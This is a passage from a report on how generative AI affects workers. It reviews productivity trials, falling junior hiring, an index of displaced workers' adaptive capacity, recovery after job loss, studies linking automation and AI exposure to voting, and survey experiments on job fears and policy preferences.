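An earlier version, *Generative AI at Work* (2023), put the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34%. It gives evidence that the assistant passed on the best agents' methods, which new agents would otherwise have learned slowly. Customers were also more satisfied, and fewer agents left.

Other trials found a similar pattern. Noy and Zhang gave people writing tasks from their own line of work, and those who could use ChatGPT wrote faster and better. According to Teutloff and colleagues, Peng and colleagues found that a coding assistant made programmers over 50% faster and that the less experienced gained most.

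AI does not always narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Schaal describes a 2023 trial by Otis and colleagues, who gave Kenyan entrepreneurs a business adviser based on GPT-4. Weaker entrepreneurs did 0.11 standard deviations worse with it, while stronger ones did 0.20 better. The weaker ones may have asked for help with harder problems, or the stronger ones may have known better which advice to follow. Entrepreneurs must also choose which problem to work on, unlike support agents, who get help with one customer's problem at a time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI improved work on tasks within its abilities but could make people less accurate on tasks beyond them. Beginners may therefore gain most when the task is well defined and the model is good at it.

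### Why firms might hire fewer of the people AI helps most

Payroll studies find that employment of young people has fallen in exposed occupations, even though firms would seem to have a reason to hire more beginners if AI makes them almost as productive as experienced workers. Erik Brynjolfsson co-wrote both the customer support trial and the best-known payroll study.

One possible answer is that firms need fewer people for the same output. Suppose a support centre has 100 new agents who each resolve 2 problems an hour and 100 experienced agents who each resolve 3, or 500 problems in total. If the assistant raises only the new agents' output, by 34%, they resolve 2.68 each and the centre can handle 568. If customers still bring only 500 problems an hour, the centre could manage with 25 fewer new agents. (If demand is elastic enough, cheaper support brings in enough extra work to keep everyone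 busy.)

The centre could instead cut about 23 experienced agents, who probably cost more. Higher productivity can therefore explain a smaller workforce, but not why the cuts fall on beginners. Firms may hire fewer beginners because they find it easier to leave vacancies unfilled than to dismiss staff, which fits the payroll evidence of reduced hiring. The assistant may also have reduced hiring directly, because the centre has fewer vacancies to fill when fewer agents leave.

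Another explanation is that senior staff now use AI to do junior tasks themselves. Trials compare beginners with AI to beginners without it, but an employer can also give AI to a senior worker and hire no beginner. A junior analyst may write a report a third faster with a model's help and still lose the work if her manager can get a usable draft in a minute. This would explain why senior employment has kept growing in exposed occupations. It also fits the finding that tasks AI can do have become less common in advertisements for junior posts.

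Some evidence suggests that people use AI for work they might once have given to others. Chin and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of work-related ChatGPT messages that matched a particular occupation's activities. In 43.5% of them, the task traditionally belonged to an occupation other than the user's. But the figure doesn't show how many of these users were senior, or whether anyone else would have done the work.

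Teutloff and colleagues propose a different kind of substitution, in which firms' own junior staff become more productive and need less help from novice freelancers. This would reconcile the trials with the freelance data, but it can't explain why firms also employ fewer young people themselves.

The contradiction may also come partly from what the trials measure. The researchers measured how much each of the company's existing support agents produced, not how many people it later hired. The losses in the payroll studies include people whom no firm hired. Both results can be true if AI helps beginners who have a job but reduces the number of jobs open to other beginners. A trial could test this by giving the tool to some firms at random and comparing their hiring with that of the other firms.

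The fall in junior hiring may also be due mostly to remote work, as Lambert and Schindler argue. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from job advertisements. If this is right, the hiring figures mostly reflect how remote work hurt beginners, while the trials show how AI helps them. The argument does not apply to the freelance losses, because the comparison group there also works remotely.

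### From freelancers to whole occupations

Data from freelance platforms can show a loss of writing work even when employment in marketing stays the same or grows. For example, a company might stop paying freelancers for product descriptions and ask its marketing assistant to produce them with ChatGPT. The freelancers would lose income, but the assistant would keep her job.

Salaried jobs are also harder to replace, because they combine many tasks and last longer. Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to traditional employment. Unlike many office jobs, the short jobs that disappeared fastest from the platforms resemble weak bundles, meaning jobs whose tasks are easy to separate.

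Short studies may also miss some effects, because firms may need years to reorganise and customers may respond slowly to lower prices. Siddiq and Zhang cover more than three years, but only for freelancers whose profiles remained on the platform. Trials of AI assistance usually end too early to show whether beginners who rely on a model become experts, or whether a firm that stopped training beginners later runs short of experienced staff.

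## Which displaced workers can recover

After losing the same kind of job in the same month, one person may find similar work within weeks while another runs out of savings and takes a job that pays less for years. Economists were studying displaced workers long before language models existed, often after plant closures and mass layoffs. Their findings help identify who would suffer most if AI caused large job losses.

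### Four things that affect recovery

Manning and Aguirre reviewed this research and chose four characteristics that affect how people cope with losing a job.

Savings allow people to keep looking instead of accepting the first offer. Danish households that lost a job cut their spending by 30% of the lost income, and drawing on readily available money accounted for half of what they did themselves to cushion the loss. It is less clear that savings lead to better-paid work. Severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not noticeably raise their next wage.

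Older workers are less likely to retrain, relocate or change occupation. In the United States, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44.

Workers with more transferable skills have more jobs open to them. When a worker's skills are 10 percentage points more transferable, the loss of earnings after displacement is 1% to 4% smaller. Within seven years, displaced workers who moved to jobs that required more skill were earning as much as they would have without being displaced, but those who moved to jobs that required less skill never caught up.

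In a dense labour market, people can more easily find another job that uses what they know. After plant closures, a labour market about 2.7 times as dense reduced displaced workers' probability of changing occupation by 3.3%.

These figures measure different outcomes, so they don't show which characteristic matters most. Retraining may also help. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* compares people in US government training programmes from 2012 to 2023 with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed occupations by about $1,470 a quarter. Workers from less exposed occupations gained more, and the return was 29% lower for trainees who aimed for AI-intensive work. Most of these people trained before employers used language models.

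### The adaptive capacity index

In January 2026 Manning and Aguirre combined the four characteristics into an index for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce. For each occupation they measured:

- **Savings:** the median worker's wealth minus unsecured debt, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles. They took the logarithm, so the step from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as the step from $10,000 to $100,000.
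- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or growing.
- **Local job density:** the number of jobs of all kinds per square mile in the places where the occupation's workers are.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

For example, suppose a clerk could move to only two other occupations, each with 100,000 jobs. One matches her skills at 0.9 but will shrink by 10%, and the other matches at 0.5 and will grow by 10%. Her transferability is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.1)/(0.9 + 1.1) = 0.68, slightly below the simple average of 0.70, because the better match is shrinking.

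The researchers then converted each of the four parts to standard deviations above or below the average and took the mean. An occupation that is 1.0 below average on savings, 0.5 below on skills, 0.2 below on density and 0.3 below on age gets −0.5. Finally, they ranked the occupations from 0 to 100, weighted by employment. A score of 20 means the occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 20% of US workers.

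They call an occupation vulnerable if it is in the top quarter for exposure, measured by the β scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. "Vulnerable" therefore means that workers in an exposed occupation would find it relatively hard to recover from losing their jobs, not that they will lose them.

Exposure and adaptive capacity have a correlation of 0.50, so more exposed workers tend to be better able to cope. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-median capacity. Savings explain much of this, as their correlation with exposure is 0.59, followed by density at 0.43. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) repeats the calculation with public data on density and finds a correlation of 0.47. This confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether people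 in occupations with high capacity scores recover faster.

The vulnerable group has 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of those covered. About 5 million are general office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries. Women make up 86% of the group, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. This overlaps with Pew's finding that women without degrees had worse employment outcomes in more exposed occupations.

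Large cities have the largest number of vulnerable workers, but these workers make up the largest share of employment in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and state governments employ many clerks. In San Jose, California, the share is only 2.9%. The share is between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of areas, so job losses among these workers would be much less geographically concentrated than those caused by robots in places like Detroit.

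### A software developer and a secretary

Manning and colleagues count software developers among the exposed workers best placed to cope. Software testers, a closely related occupation, have almost the same exposure as secretaries but much higher adaptive capacity. The last column uses a formula from the January paper, the square root of exposure × (1 − adaptive capacity), with both measured from 0 to 1.

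| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers | Classed as vulnerable | Vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software testers and quality analysts | 60% | 97 | 200,000 | No | 0.13 |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million | Yes | 0.71 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million | Yes | 0.62 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 | No | 0.76 |

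Suppose a developer and a secretary both lose their jobs, and each would need four months to find a comparable one. Each needs $2,500 a month beyond unemployment benefits. The developer has $30,000 in savings and can wait. The secretary has $4,000, which lasts about seven weeks, so she may have to take a shop job that makes little use of her experience. If the research on moves to less skilled work applies to her, her pay may never fully recover.

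Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, but only moderate adaptive capacity for such an exposed group. Manning and Aguirre say that well-paid occupations like this one score lower because their workers are older or have more specialised skills. Adaptive capacity also varies widely within occupations. In an example from Manning and colleagues, a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries gets the same score as a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market.

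### Why two totals are in circulation

The January paper's figure for the vulnerable group is 6.1 million, but Manning and Aguirre put it at 3.3 million in the abstract on the web page for the study's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek (2026).

| | January 2026 paper | Book abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 356 | 300 |
| Share of US workforce | 95.9% | 91.9% |
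| Workers in the most exposed quarter | 37.1 million | 34.7 million |
| Of these, with above-median capacity | 26.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Vulnerable workers | 6.1 million | 3.3 million |

The book was due out in September 2026, after the January paper, but the book's abstract is undated and may come from an earlier draft. The January paper covers more occupations. Its introduction and conclusion describe the vulnerable workers in the same words as the book's abstract, but its own abstract uses different words, as if the researchers had rewritten only that part. These differences suggest, but do not prove, that 6.1 million is the newer estimate.

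Wider coverage probably explains only part of the difference. The January paper reports 2.4 million more highly exposed workers than the book abstract but 2.8 million more vulnerable ones, so some occupations probably also crossed the cutoff for adaptive capacity.

The total depends heavily on the cutoff. General office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents score 22, 23 and 24, just below the cutoff of 25, and account for 3.8 million of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers. With a cutoff of 20, the total in the January figures would be 2.3 million. Raising the cutoff to just above 30 would add receptionists and translators and bring the total to 7.4 million.

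The choice of data and method can also move whole occupations into or out of the vulnerable group. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, describes a September 2025 draft that included customer service jobs in the group. By January, customer service representatives were no longer in it. He also questions the exclusion of housing, many households' main form of saving, and the equal weight given to all four parts of the measure. He would prefer weights based on evidence of how much each part helps people withstand a job loss. The finding that clerical workers are less protected than professionals is therefore more reliable than any particular total. Manning and Aguirre report that it holds across most of the alternative versions they tried.

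### Older workers or beginners

The index treats older age as a weakness, although payroll studies find that employment in exposed occupations has fallen mainly among people in their early twenties. These findings are compatible because the index concerns what happens after someone loses a job. A 58-year-old secretary may be unlikely to lose her job, but losing it may hurt her more than it would hurt a 24-year-old.

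Manning and Aguirre chose the share of workers aged 55 or over because the evidence on older workers is more established. They acknowledge that findings on young workers are mixed and that recent research shows higher costs at both ends of the age range, so they also tried versions of the index that include the share of workers under 25. They report that clerical occupations remained the most vulnerable.

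A small loss can also add up over a long career. Suppose a 25-year-old earns 3% less than she otherwise would for 40 years, and a 58-year-old earns 10% less for seven years. Ignoring pay rises and interest, the younger worker loses 1.2 years' pay and the older one 0.7. Papanikolaou makes the related point that future earnings are a much larger part of a young person's total wealth.

Neither version of the index can measure the harm to people whom no firm hires, because both cover only workers already in an occupation. If employers stop recruiting 22-year-olds, the share of workers over 55 rises and the occupation's score falls, even though the older workers have lost nothing. If the index counted a large share of under-25s as a weakness, the occupation would seem more secure as beginners disappeared from it.

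Evidence from earlier technologies doesn't consistently support the focus on older workers either. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) linked patents to the earnings of individual American workers. According to Papanikolaou's summary, technologies that replaced labour reduced the earnings of existing workers, with no systematic difference by age. Technologies that made labour more productive raised the earnings of new entrants but also reduced those of many existing workers, especially older and relatively well-paid ones.

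Papanikolaou suggested that AI might similarly displace established workers while younger entrants benefit. The payroll data so far show almost the reverse. Part of the difference may be due to measurement, since studies of earnings include only entrants who find a job.

### Workers already displaced from exposed jobs

The first estimates of how workers from AI-exposed jobs recover come from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, as reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank's economist Pierfrancesco Mei used a US government survey on what happened to people who had lost a job in the previous three years. His sample had more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025.

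People who had lost exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find new work, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, compared with about three weeks for those under 35. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work.

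The one-year figure warrants particular caution because the latest survey recorded employment in January 2026, when almost nobody who lost a job during 2025 had been out of work for a full year. The data also include people who lost exposed jobs whether or not AI was the reason.

The delay is similar to the one Goldman found for earlier technologies. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on the bank's study of more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. Those displaced from occupations that technology had disrupted took about a month longer to find work than people who lost jobs in more stable fields. Their earnings losses were also over 3% larger, mainly because they moved into more routine, less skilled jobs. Lichtenberg reports that over ten years, younger, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology. This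 broadly supports the index's use of age and density.

Official figures for all displaced workers, whether or not their jobs were exposed to language models, show that older workers are less likely to return to work. Among people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in it, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were employed in January 2026, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Some of the older group may have chosen to retire.

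Goldman's results are harder to reconcile with the finding that exposed workers generally have more adaptive capacity. Such workers might be expected to find work sooner than others who are displaced, but Goldman found that they took a month longer. Savings could account for some of the delay, because people who can afford to wait search for longer. Savings are a less convincing explanation for exposed workers' higher unemployment after a year.

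A better explanation may be that employers are cutting back on similar jobs at the same time. Manning and colleagues warn that their index rests mostly on evidence from local job losses and may be less informative when AI affects related occupations at the same time. A developer whose company closes can normally take her skills to another software firm. If most software firms have stopped hiring, her savings still give her more time to search, but her skills help her less in getting the jobs she would normally apply for.

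## Voting in places and occupations affected by automation

Workers harmed by automation can now respond by voting as well as by looking for another job. Most English workers could not vote in 1811, when the Luddites began smashing the textile machines that threatened their livelihoods. Studies of Western Europe and the United States have linked industrial robots to gains for nationalist parties and candidates. Studies of AI disagree about which parties gain, largely because they measure different things.

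### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Radical-right parties combine nationalism with strong opposition to immigration. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) tested whether robots had increased support for these parties in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used the European Social Survey, which records people's jobs, opinions and votes.

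Scoring people by their current job would miss some of those whom robots had already displaced. A welder who lost his job and now drives a delivery van would count as a driver. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated each person's exposure in three steps:

1. They used employment patterns from before robots spread to estimate how likely a person with similar skills and demographic characteristics in the same region was to work in each occupation.
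2. They combined these probabilities with a score for how easily machines could do each occupation's work.
3. They adjusted the result for how fast the country was adopting robots in that year.

Suppose that before robots spread, 40% of men in one region with a given level of education had jobs with an automation score of 0.8, and the other 60% had jobs with a score of 0.2. Whatever job he has now, a man from this group gets a score of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 before the adjustment for robots.

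People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to a summary by the researchers' university, Bocconi. This gap is large given that average support in the sample was only about 5%. The gap between the most and least exposed people varied by region, from just over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 to 6.5 points in the North region of France in 2002.

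*We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace in other countries, which made domestic economic troubles less likely to distort the result. It again found more support for nationalist and radical-right parties. The 2021 result also held after adjusting for globalisation, hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and perceived threats to status. If robots make people more hostile to immigrants, adjusting for that hostility would understate the total effect of robots.

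### From lost status to a radical vote

Automation can affect how people vote even if they don't blame robots for their problems. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to automation felt worse off, were less likely to have a permanent contract and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The 2019 paper also reports that they were less confident of their ability to influence politics. People who have lost faith in the established parties may turn to one that promises to restore an earlier way of life.

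The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, summarises research suggesting that fear of losing status does more than hardship to increase support for the radical right. The radical right appeals to routine workers and to people who are "just about managing" but expect their position to get worse. People already in hardship are more likely to lose interest in politics. If this is right, the voters who move to the radical right are often workers who have kept their jobs but fear losing them. The institute cautions that researchers find it hard to measure how people perceive their own risk.

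People can also change their vote without changing their basic values. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) used a British survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly from 1991 to 2008. Contrary to its hypothesis, the paper found no significant shift toward authoritarianism among routine workers. Some of these workers may always have held views close to the radical right's but begun to vote on them only when they felt less secure.

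### Robots and the 2016 US election

Donald Trump promised in 2016 to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing, though he barely mentioned technology. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether the spread of robots had helped him win. Using an approach similar to Acemoglu and Restrepo's, they calculated how much exposure to robots rose in each commuting zone between 2011 and 2015. They compared that increase with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

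The Republican share rose by 1.33 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. This comparison does not isolate the effect of robots, because the more exposed counties also had fewer graduates, higher unemployment and more rural areas. When Frey and colleagues compared counties within the same state and accounted for population, industry, offshoring and Chinese imports, the gap shrank to about 0.36 points.

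To reduce the influence of local slumps, they also predicted each area's exposure from its 1980 industries, which gave a gap of about 0.86 points. A second version, using robot adoption in Europe, became too imprecise to be useful once they included all the other factors.

The researchers used the 1980-based estimate to calculate what would have happened if exposure had risen less. The table shows Trump's lead over Hillary Clinton in percentage points, and a minus sign means Clinton leads.

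| | Actual result | Rise in exposure 10% smaller | 75% smaller | 95% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Clinton's electoral votes (270 needed) | 232 | 248 | 258 | 278 |

The evidence that robots affected how people voted is much stronger than the evidence that they changed who won. Clinton wins only in the last column, and only because Pennsylvania flips by a hundredth of a percentage point. With the smaller estimate behind the 0.36-point gap, the same calculation would flip only Michigan, and Trump would still win. In such a close election, many other small influences could also have changed the result.

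County results also cannot show who changed their vote. A laid-off machinist might have stayed at home while a shopkeeper who had lost his customers voted for Trump. A single election also cannot show whether these voters wanted a radical candidate or just a change of party, since a Democrat was president in 2016. The European study handles both problems better because it has data on individuals and covers many elections under different governments.

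In a 2014 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% of Americans aged 25 to 54 without jobs said that technology replacing jobs was a reason they were not working, and 32% mentioned jobs going overseas.

### Workers who gain from digital technology

Robots mostly threaten factory workers, but computers and software have also raised the pay of many people who use them. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) studied how these "ordinary winners" vote. They combined a long-running survey that re-interviewed the same British workers with figures on how much computing and communications equipment each industry had between 1997 and 2017. They could then compare each worker's politics before and after the industry invested, so fixed traits such as upbringing cannot explain the results.

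Digital investment raised pay for workers with middle and high levels of education without substantially raising unemployment. These workers became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives and to support whichever party was in government. Support for the Conservatives and support for the governing party are distinct effects, since Labour governed until 2010. There was some evidence that unskilled workers moved towards right-wing populists when their industry invested more.

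Gallego and colleagues conclude that a majority of workers benefited and helped to stabilise the political system, while a minority became more open to parties that oppose it. But the study covers people who stayed in the labour market, so it could miss some of the most serious losses. Those who benefited were largely educated office workers whose tasks language models can now do. They may continue to support the established parties if AI complements their work as earlier software did, but some could start to vote like workers who lost out to robots if it replaces them.

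### Three conflicting results on AI

Three studies reach different conclusions about the political effects of AI. In the first, *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?*, Padilla finds that AI has the same effect as robots. People in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. The study uses three rounds of the European Social Survey in 26 countries and measures exposure by how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI patents describe.

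Padilla also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this relationship could operate through other attitudes. The results point to falling trust in politics and to people blaming migration for problems that technology had caused. The explanation proposed for robots is similar. But each survey round sampled different people, so the data can't establish that exposure came before distrust.

In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) reports nearly the opposite for Western Europe. People in more exposed occupations were less likely to favour redistribution, less likely to support the left or the populist right (which largely overlaps with the radical right), and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall argues that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to raise their productivity and therefore their pay, which gives them less reason to want higher taxes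 and benefits. He notes that populist-right parties increasingly favour welfare spending, so voters who oppose redistribution could turn against them too.

Exposed occupations are often well paid, and well-paid people tend to oppose redistribution whether or not they use AI. The survey evidence is therefore convincing only to the extent that it separates the effect of exposure from that of income. Lall also ran experiments, which can test the argument about expectations more directly.

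#### American counties that advertise AI jobs

Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, found that AI helped the Democrats. They used millions of online job advertisements to measure how the share of vacancies listing AI skills changed in each occupation. For each of 2,715 counties, they weighted these changes by each occupation's share of local jobs in about 2009 and compared the result with the change in votes between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

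Compared with similar counties, the Democratic vote share was 3.4 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of AI demand. The effect was about 5 points in Republican strongholds and 2 points in Democratic ones. The same method showed no such effect between 2016 and 2020, before firms widely used AI, which makes it less likely that these counties were already moving towards the Democrats.

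The researchers suggest two reasons. The first is that voters reward the president's party when the local economy does well. In a separate survey, moderates and independents in places with more AI demand were less likely to be unemployed and thought better of the economy and of then-President Joe Biden. The second is that AI jobs attract graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. The share of graduates grew with AI demand in Democratic areas but not in Republican strongholds.

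First, a boom under a Republican president should help Republicans, so the result does not mean that AI generally moves voters to the left. Antoniades and colleagues describe it as a coincidence that the incumbent party was on the left.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. One standard deviation is only about 0.1% of vacancies, or 10 advertisements in a county with 10,000. The people hired for these jobs could not move 3.4% of the vote by themselves. Either AI jobs brought much wider growth, or they appeared in places that were growing for other reasons, which the study did not fully account for. The paper also estimates that the Democrats' margin of victory rose by about 0.5 points. A party that takes 3.4 points from its only serious rival should increase its lead by 6.8, so the two figures are consistent only if they use different definitions.

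### Why the AI studies disagree

The three studies measure different experiences, so they do not directly conflict. Padilla's scores depend on what inventors want AI to do, Lall's argument depends on what workers expect to gain, and the American scores rise when firms advertise for people with AI skills.

In one town, a software company might hire five machine-learning engineers while an insurer uses a chatbot to avoid replacing ten clerks. The American measure would count the engineers' jobs as a rise in AI demand but miss the clerks who were never hired. An occupational score would class both the engineers and the remaining clerks as exposed. If the engineers vote for the governing party and the clerks vote against it, the finding depends on which group the measure captures.

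The disagreement between the two European studies is more puzzling, because both compare people by occupation. They may disagree partly because different exposure scores rank jobs differently. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which occupations and sectors are vulnerable. Webb's patent scores, for example, placed production workers as well as professionals among the more exposed. If Padilla's patent measure does the same, some of the voters it classes as "AI-exposed" may be factory workers, a group that already supported the radical right for other reasons.

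Another possibility is that exposure has opposite effects depending on whether AI complements the worker. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* tested this by scoring occupations separately for exposure and complementarity. Workers in occupations with high complementarity and higher exposure were less supportive of redistribution and right-wing populists, as in Lall's results. Those in occupations with high complementarity but no exposure were more supportive of both. They may feel left out of AI's benefits because their skills would suit it but their jobs give them little contact with it.

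The same study found that the first relationship had weakened over the previous two decades while the second had grown stronger. Language models cannot have caused a two-decade-old pattern, so AI exposure scores may partly capture older differences between occupations, such as the gap between professional and manual work.

### Which measure captures work lost to a language model

None of these studies measures work lost to language models. Padilla used survey interviews conducted between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The table compares what each study measures with the losses it could miss.

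| Study | What raises the measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Padilla | AI patents describe tasks in a person's occupation | Whether an employer uses the technology |
| Lall | A person works in an AI-exposed occupation, where workers tend to expect gains | Losses that workers do not expect |
| Antoniades and colleagues | More local vacancies ask for AI skills | Vacancies that firms never advertise because of AI |

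In *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, Inglese (2025) comes closest to measuring lost work. He estimated which jobs British graduates in 18 fields of study usually enter, how exposed those jobs are to AI and how the number of vacancies for them changed. If employers advertise fewer posts for translators, for instance, the prospects of language graduates get worse. He then linked these changes to repeated survey responses from the same people between 2017 and 2024, focusing on those who were still in education before ChatGPT's release.

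People in more exposed fields moved slightly to the left. For each additional standard deviation of exposure, support for redistribution rose by at most 0.02 points on a five-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant for two of the three measures of exposure. There was no clear change in support for Labour or for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. In a separate comparison of opinion before and after ChatGPT's release, support for Labour rose by about 1 percentage point on one of the three measures. Labour was in opposition for most of this period, so that result might reflect dissatisfaction with the government.

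These effects are very small, but the study looks at the right group, since payroll data suggest that AI may first harm people trying to enter a profession. However, vacancies also fell after 2022 for other reasons, including higher interest rates, and students may notice that jobs are scarce without connecting this to AI.

Researchers could also ask workers what they expect. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* reports a British survey that asked people separately about the risks and the opportunities they saw for themselves, because the two may affect politics differently. It also compared the answers with experts' exposure scores. The answers are useful for testing Lall's argument, but they don't show whether people have actually lost their jobs.

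In *Political Implications of Firm-Level Exposure to Automation*, Kurer and Allardice propose using job advertisements to identify Swiss employers that are adopting AI and linking them to a household survey that records how people vote. This should distinguish between two accountants if only one works for a firm that is adopting AI. Applicants whom these firms turned away would still be difficult to include. The most direct test would compare how the same people voted before and after they lost work or failed to find it, in places where researchers also knew how employers were using language models.

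### The Brookings map

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026), published in June by the research institute Brookings, maps AI exposure and votes in the United States. It averages Anthropic's figures for observed exposure across the jobs in each county. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. These 62, which include Manhattan, San Francisco and Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley, had 75% of the 100 counties' population.

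The pattern was similar for states, but less consistent. Massachusetts, New York and California were among the most exposed, while Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota had low exposure and voted Republican. But Arizona and Georgia, both among the 15 most exposed states, also voted Republican in 2024. Exposure varied within a fairly narrow range, from about 10% in the least exposed states to 17% in the most exposed areas.

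Muro and colleagues say the map shows a correlation, not a causal effect. Graduates are more likely than other people to do office work that involves AI, to live in or near large cities and to vote Democratic. A county with many graduates will therefore tend to have high exposure to AI and a high Democratic vote, even if AI has not affected how anyone votes.

Suppose that two counties differ only in their share of graduates, and that nobody's vote depends on AI. In both counties, graduates have an average exposure of 20% and give the Democrats 60% of their votes, while non-graduates have an average exposure of 10% and give the Democrats 40%.

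| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of graduates | 60% | 20% |
| Average exposure | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16% | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12% |
| Democratic vote | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52% | 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44% |

If County A is more exposed to AI and votes Democratic, while County B is less exposed and votes Republican, a map would show the same pattern as if AI had affected how they vote.

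Data on individuals support this explanation. Bloom and Makridis found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they compared people with similar education. Among people with similar education who also worked in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more.

The timing also counts against an effect of AI on these votes, since Manhattan and San Francisco had voted Democratic for decades before anyone used a language model. The map shows how counties voted in one election, whereas the studies by Frey and colleagues and by Antoniades and colleagues measured changes between two elections, which at least removes long-standing differences between places from the comparison.

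Muro and colleagues suggest that the most exposed Democratic counties could become centres of anxiety about AI before and after the November 2026 midterm elections. That is plausible, but a county average cannot show how the county's programmers and secretaries vote.

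## Survey experiments on AI, job fears and policy preferences

The Brookings map of American counties cannot separate the effect of AI on votes from that of education. Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose who receives a piece of information or tries a tool. If half the respondents read that AI will destroy jobs and the other half read that it will create them, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, including in education and past votes. Any difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must then come from what they read.

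Researchers can detect smaller effects with larger samples. If opinion is evenly divided, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 percentage points between groups of 500 people. With 3,000 in each group, that gap falls to about 2.5 points.

### Self-interest and concern for society

Political scientists have two main explanations for why AI might increase demand for government help. In the self-interest account, people who learn what AI can do feel that their own jobs are at risk, so they want insurance such as unemployment benefits. In the "sociotropic" account, people are concerned for society. They may expect to gain from AI themselves and still want the government to protect those who lose their jobs through no fault of their own.

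The self-interest and sociotropic accounts both predict more support for social policy, so researchers cannot tell them apart from a rise in support alone. They also need to know whether people feel more at risk themselves, which only the self-interest account requires.

Ordinary surveys mostly fit the self-interest account, at least for benefits. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews this research and reports that most studies link technological risk to support for compensation or redistribution. Both this paper and *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) note that the link with support for training is much weaker.

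Experiments have given the self-interest account less support. Haslberger and colleagues describe an experiment by Aina Gallego and others in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technology down but not for compensation. Baobao Zhang found in experiments that similar information changed people's beliefs about automation but not their policy preferences.

Zhang and Anil Menon later tested whether a more imminent threat would have more effect. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. Reading any of the forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment, but not support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025).

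Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, although the 2026 forecast should have raised it most if self-interest were driving opinion. The researchers suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more believable (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). If so, the experiment is a weaker test of self-interest, since people who don't believe a warning have no new reason to want insurance.

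### Using ChatGPT at work tasks

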